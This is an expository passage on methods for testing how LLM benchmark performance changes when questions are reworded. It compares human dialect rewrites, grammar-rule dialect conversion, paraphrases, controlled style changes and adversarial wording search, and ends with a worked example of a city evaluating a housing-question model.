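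GPT-4o's large drop came mostly from one benchmark. On the 240 planning problems, which ask for the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. That is about 113 fewer correct answers, out of a total drop of about 141. When Lin and colleagues told it to reason step by step, its score fell only 10 points on the planning problems and about 4 overall. So most of the original drop reflects how GPT-4o approached the planning problems rather than a general difficulty with the dialect.

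In contrast, Llama 3.1 70B did much better on the dialect versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, solving 92% of them compared with 68% of the sampled originals. The writers had also reworded the instructions that come with each problem, including how to present the answer, and the new instructions may have led the model to show its working. The dialect itself is unlikely to have made the arithmetic easier. A tester who wants to measure the effect of a user's wording should keep such instructions fixed.

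### What hand-writing does not guarantee

Human writers can change a question's meaning too. Lin and colleagues quote the dialect version of a ReDial problem about someone selling gingerbread and apple pie. He sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, when he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie".

GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which contradicts the first statement. Lin and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, but it is the literal meaning of the sentence. The problem makes sense only if he sold 15 boxes in total on Sunday, so the rewrite seems to have added "more" by mistake and still passed all the checks.

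A rewrite can also make a problem easier. One programming problem asks for a function that decides whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and it includes two sample results. The writer added an explanation of why the first sample gives "False" and the second gives "True".

ReDial also has no baseline in which the same 13 people reworded the problems in standard English, so the 6.8-point drop combines the effect of the dialect with the effect of rewording itself. The rewording effect could be considerable if models had seen the original problems in training. Lin and colleagues partly guarded against this by giving every programming function the same neutral name.

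The 13 writers are a narrow group. Of the 11 who gave some personal details, all were aged 23 to 35 and had at least a bachelor's degree, and nine were men. Lin and colleagues could afford only one writer per problem. ReDial therefore estimates an average over a small set of educated young speakers. This is a sounder basis than a language model's version of the dialect, but it gives little evidence about how older speakers write, for example.

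Careful rewording is also of limited use without an answer key. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote 15 prompts by hand in nine styles, including polite, aggressive and jargon-heavy. The prompts asked for opinions, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness. GPT-4.1 answered the original and rewritten prompts, then rated how close its answer to each rewrite was to its answer to the original. The average ratings were between 3.1 and 3.7 out of 5. But GPT-4.1 might also answer the same prompt differently if asked twice, and without ratings for such pairs we can't tell how much of the difference came from the style.

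### Dialect by rule

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) uses grammar rules to change standard American English into 50 other varieties of English. The rules cover 189 of the 235 grammatical features in a catalogue compiled by linguists. One rule drops the ending from a verb, as in "He speak English". Another replaces "there is" with "it's", as in "It's some food in the fridge".

A rule works on the structure of a sentence. The software first labels each word's part of speech and its relation to the other words, then looks for the pattern the rule applies to. One rule for colloquial Singapore English applies to passive sentences that name who did the action, such as "The dog was bitten by the snake". The rule keeps the subject, adds "give", moves "the snake" before the verb and puts the verb in its basic form, producing "The dog give the snake bite".

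The catalogue also records how common each feature is in each variety. The software applies a rule every time its pattern occurs if the feature is obligatory, 60% of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. A tester can turn single rules on and off or change how often they apply to find out which feature causes an error. Ziems and colleagues suspected, for instance, that missing prepositions accounted for much of the loss on Singapore English.

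To validate the rules, 72 speakers of ten varieties checked about 19,000 pairs of sentences and marked any change that sounded ungrammatical. Of the 92 rules whose accuracy Ziems and colleagues report, 74 were more than 95% accurate, and the worst was 82% accurate. But 29 of the speakers spoke Chicano English, and only one spoke urban African American English.

Small errors add up when several rules change the same sentence. If each rule is 95% accurate and eight of them change a question, the question has a 66% chance of having no mistakes. The Indian English results were about the same: the rules changed 85% of the questions, and speakers found 66.1% of the changed questions correct. For Chicano English, which is closer to standard American English, the rules changed 22% of the questions, and 82.7% of those were correct.

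The average loss also depends on how many questions the rules change. If a model loses 5 points on the changed Chicano questions and nothing on the rest, its overall loss is about 1 point. *Endive* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025), another dialect benchmark, leaves out translations that are nearly identical to the original. This makes the test more demanding, but its average loss will be larger than the loss on a typical message from a speaker of the dialect.

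These dialect rules don't change vocabulary, because word choice varies in ways that no general rule describes. The rules are based on features that linguists recorded in speech, and *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that applying them to benchmark questions assumes that people use the same grammar when they type. People may write differently from how they speak, and may make typing errors that the rules don't imitate. The rules also don't account for when a speaker would switch to more standard grammar, as many do when writing to a bank.

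### Why two studies disagree about the rules

Ziems and colleagues tested the rules on CoQA, the benchmark that Truong and colleagues also used. They changed only the questions and left the passages in standard English.

For Indian English, Ziems and colleagues compared the raw output of the rules with a version that speakers had corrected. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019 that are now only of historical interest. RoBERTa's score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 81.8 on the standard questions, 76.1 on the raw output and 77.7 on the corrected questions. The raw output therefore exaggerated the loss. Ziems and colleagues conclude that their synthetic tests give a lower limit on how well a model will do on the dialect.

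Lin and colleagues found the opposite. They applied the same kind of rules to the ReDial problems at four densities and tested five models. More dialect features generally meant lower scores, but even at full density, the scores of every model except the small Phi-3 Mini fell much less than they did on the human rewrites.

The two groups gave people different tasks. In the CoQA study, speakers saw questions that the rules had already changed, and either rephrased or removed the ungrammatical parts. These corrections could only fix the grammar or bring the text closer to standard English, so they added little that the rules had not. The ReDial writers started from the original problem and could rephrase all of it. They added fillers, idioms (such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer") and whole new sentences.

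Part of ReDial's larger drop is therefore probably due to aspects of the dialect that rules miss, as Lin and colleagues argue. Another part may be due to changed meaning, since a writer who rephrases everything has more chances to add a stray "more" than a rule that drops a verb ending, which has almost none. To separate the two causes, a researcher could have speakers of the dialect solve the dialect versions without seeing the originals, and compare the models only on problems the speakers solved.

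The Indian English result doesn't establish that models generally do at least as well on human-written text as on rule-based tests, so a model that does well on those tests may still do badly on what people write.

### Paraphrase without a persona

A plain paraphrase, much like a baseline rewrite, changes the words without aiming for a particular voice. In the largest of these studies, by Lunardi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The 34 models tested lost accuracy on the reworded questions but largely kept their ranking. On average, they gave the same answer to all six versions of a question only 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

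Lunardi and colleagues estimated average scores by drawing one of the six versions of each question at random, scoring the models on the resulting test, and repeating this 1,000 times. On MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the typical random mixture. Five did about equally well, and one did worse.

Models ranked similarly on the originals and the paraphrases, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. But 34 models form 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 still allows about 28 of those pairs to swap places. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap, and a choice between a strong model and a weak one should hold. Models with similar scores, which are the ones people most often need to compare, could still change order.

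The study also shows why consistency alone is a poor measure of robustness. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent, which puzzled Lunardi and colleagues. Some of the weakest models may have been perfectly consistent only because they always chose the same option number, regardless of the question. In the study's results, several of these models have identical or almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, at about the level of guessing, which is what this behavior would produce.

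Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and part of their evidence is that the models averaged 54% accuracy on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. But the accuracies would also match if both paraphrases had lost meaning equally often.

Two of the instructions to GPT-4o mini create risks of this kind. One was to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question that asks which statement is not true. The other was that if the text was a fragment, the model should "complete it in a natural way". HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description, so completing the description could give away the answer or rule it out.

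Memorisation may also contribute to the drop. The benchmarks became public between 2017 and 2020, and a model trained on a question may answer it correctly in its original wording but not when it is paraphrased. Lunardi and colleagues checked for this by comparing older and newer benchmarks. More models tended to do better on the original wording than on paraphrases in the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks this could easily be chance.

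If models do better on the original questions partly because they have memorized them, every method that compares rewrites with the originals will exaggerate the effect of wording. Persona tests mostly avoid this problem when they compare persona rewrites with baseline rewrites, because a model is unlikely to have seen either.

### Varying one kind of style at a time

Rahman and Lybarger (2025), in *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, asked a model for particular styles without describing a person. Their benchmark, SPQA, varies reading level, formality and medical knowledge separately. GPT-4o rewrote 350 health questions posted on Reddit, each with an expert's answer, in eight styles. Ten models answered the originals and the rewrites, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the expert's.

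Before the main test, five people trained in health informatics checked 120 other rewrites, 15 in each style.

| Rating | Style achieved | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Partly | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| No | 10.0% | 0.8% |

Rahman and Lybarger say that over 99% of the rewrites preserved meaning, but this figure includes rewrites that only partly preserved it. Of the 120 rewrites, 16 lost at least some of their meaning.

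In their published example, the rewrite loses details that would matter to a doctor. The original post, about a woman in chronic pain, says that a car accident severed her left foot and that surgeons re-attached it. The version for an elementary school reading level says she "hurt her foot and leg". It is 96 words long, compared with 364 for the original.

The models nearly always answered the rewritten questions less well than the originals. The table shows correctness scores from 0 to 1 for the original questions, followed by the change in score for each style of rewriting. It covers four of the ten models and four of the eight styles.

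| Model | Original | Informal | Formal | Layperson | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

SPQA has no neutral rewrite as a baseline, but comparing paired styles can partly make up for this. GPT-4o rewrote both the formal and informal versions, so subtracting one version's score from the other's removes some of the effect of rewriting. By this comparison, formal questions lower these models' scores by 0.01 to 0.04 more than informal ones do. Questions in expert language lower them by 0.03 to 0.08 more than those in a layperson's words.

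This is roughly the reverse of what Truong and colleagues found. Their best personas wrote in academic and technical language, and their worst wrote simply. One reason for the difference may be that people wrote the original Reddit posts in everyday language, so an expert version has to change them more.

A formal rewrite may have to add information the patient didn't give. For example, changing "my chest feels tight" to "angina" adds a diagnosis. Results from one benchmark are not enough to conclude that language models in general perform better on formal or informal writing.

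The styles also overlap. Rahman and Lybarger define the graduate reading level partly by its specialised terms, which are also the main feature of expert language. The judging adds more noise. Human raters agreed only moderately on answer quality, with a correlation of 0.47, and GPT-4o's correlation with them was 0.36. GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, so any biases in the model could affect both the rewriting and the judging.

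### Searching for a wording that fails

An adversarial search starts from a question that the evaluated model answers correctly. The tester decides which changes to permit, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a word with a synonym. A program then finds the words that matter most to the answer, often by leaving out one word at a time and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. It tries the permitted changes on those words, keeps the most damaging one, and continues until the model answers incorrectly or the search reaches a limit.

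The program has to take such shortcuts because there are so many combinations. If a question has ten replaceable words with ten alternatives each, there are 100 ways to change one word but almost 26 billion ways to change any number of them.

Random noise is a much weaker test. Lin and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard ReDial problems until the text was harder for a model to predict than the dialect versions. The two larger models they tried, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, still did better on the misspelled problems than on the dialect. Because the errors were random, the result doesn't show how much harm a search for the most damaging errors could have done.

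Changing words one at a time can easily produce text that nobody would write. "Strong" and "powerful" are synonyms, but people don't say "powerful tea". Such changes can also alter the meaning. In the question about the train, a list of synonyms might include "moments" for "minutes", and that substitution would remove the unit needed to answer the question.

A search for failures also turns up a disproportionate share of faulty changes, because the model will probably get a question wrong if the question has lost its meaning. Suppose that 2% of the permitted changes alter the meaning, and that the model fails on 90% of those but only 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 changes, 180 lead to failures on faulty questions and 98 lead to failures on sound ones. About 65% of the failures that the search can find therefore come from the tester's faulty changes, even though 98% of all the changes preserved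 the meaning. The same problem arises when someone looks through 1,200 personas for the rewrites with the worst results.

People therefore have to read the failures before counting them. As with persona rewrites, even a confirmed failure doesn't show how many users will run into the problem.

Comparing models on adversarial changes is difficult because the search for those changes produces different questions for each model. Testing every model on the changes found against one model puts that model at a disadvantage. It is fairer to run the same search against every model, with the same permitted changes and limit on attempts.

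### The methods side by side

These ratings are rough judgments based on the studies above and on what is known about persona rewrites.

| Method | Control over a single feature | Realism | Risk of changed meaning | Coverage | Cost | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona rewrites | Low, better with listed habits | Uncertain, prone to stereotypes | Moderate to high | Very wide | Low, plus checking | Good only if the rewrites are saved |
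| Plain paraphrase | Low | Readable, but in one voice | Low with a good rewriter | Many wordings, few styles | Low | Good only if the rewrites are saved |
| Separate styles, as in SPQA | Moderate, since styles overlap | Uncertain | Moderate | The chosen styles | Low, plus checking | Good only if the rewrites are saved |
| Rewrites by people | Low | High for the writers involved | Low to moderate | Narrow | High | Texts reusable, but other writers would differ |
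| Grammar rules | High | Grammar only | Low per rule, but errors add up | Many dialects of English | Low once the rules exist | High |
| Adversarial search | High | Often low | High among the failures found | Small changes to each question | Many attempts per question | Low, since results depend on the model |

No method is good at both control and realism, which is the main reason to combine methods. Grammar rules can isolate a single feature because they change nothing else, but people who write in a dialect seldom change only one feature.

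### From a weak persona to a confirmed failure

Suppose a city wants to use a language model to answer residents' questions about housing. It has a benchmark of 2,000 questions with known answers and wants to know whether some residents will get worse answers because of how they write.

Persona rewrites are the best place to start, because they can cover hundreds of styles with little effort. Testers use half of the questions to find the styles with the lowest scores, then check those styles on the other half. They also compare every persona rewrite with a baseline rewrite. For example, a model might lose 8 points on questions reworded by elderly personas, whose rewrites are long and full of hedges.

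To find out which feature is responsible, researchers need a method with more control. They could write one version of each question that is longer but has no hedges, and another that adds hedges while keeping the original length. If the weak style were a dialect, they could use grammar rules to add one feature at a time.

The testers then ask older residents to reword a random sample of the questions, working from the originals. If the residents only correct the persona rewrites, they will keep much of the language model's style, as the speakers who corrected the Indian English questions probably kept much of what the rules had produced. If they reword only questions that the tested model got wrong, some of its scores will improve by luck. The residents should also write a plain version of each question, to provide the human baseline that ReDial lacks.

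If the wording changes the result on 15% of questions, in either direction, the testers need about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 5 points. With 100 questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 7 points. Testing 470 questions in two versions each takes the most resources of any part of the work, so the testers can't do it for every style.

If the model's score drops about as much on the residents' questions as on the persona rewrites, the weakness affects people like them. If the score barely drops, the persona rewrites either lost content or exaggerated the style.

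Adversarial search is most useful as a last step, for the few questions where even a rare mistake would do serious harm, such as how many days a tenant has to appeal against an eviction. Starting from the residents' own wording makes the results more natural, but someone still has to read every failure.

The city shouldn't spend its whole budget on the styles with low scores, since a high score on persona rewrites doesn't rule out problems for real users. The testers should also collect some questions from groups whose personas had high scores, especially speakers of local dialects.
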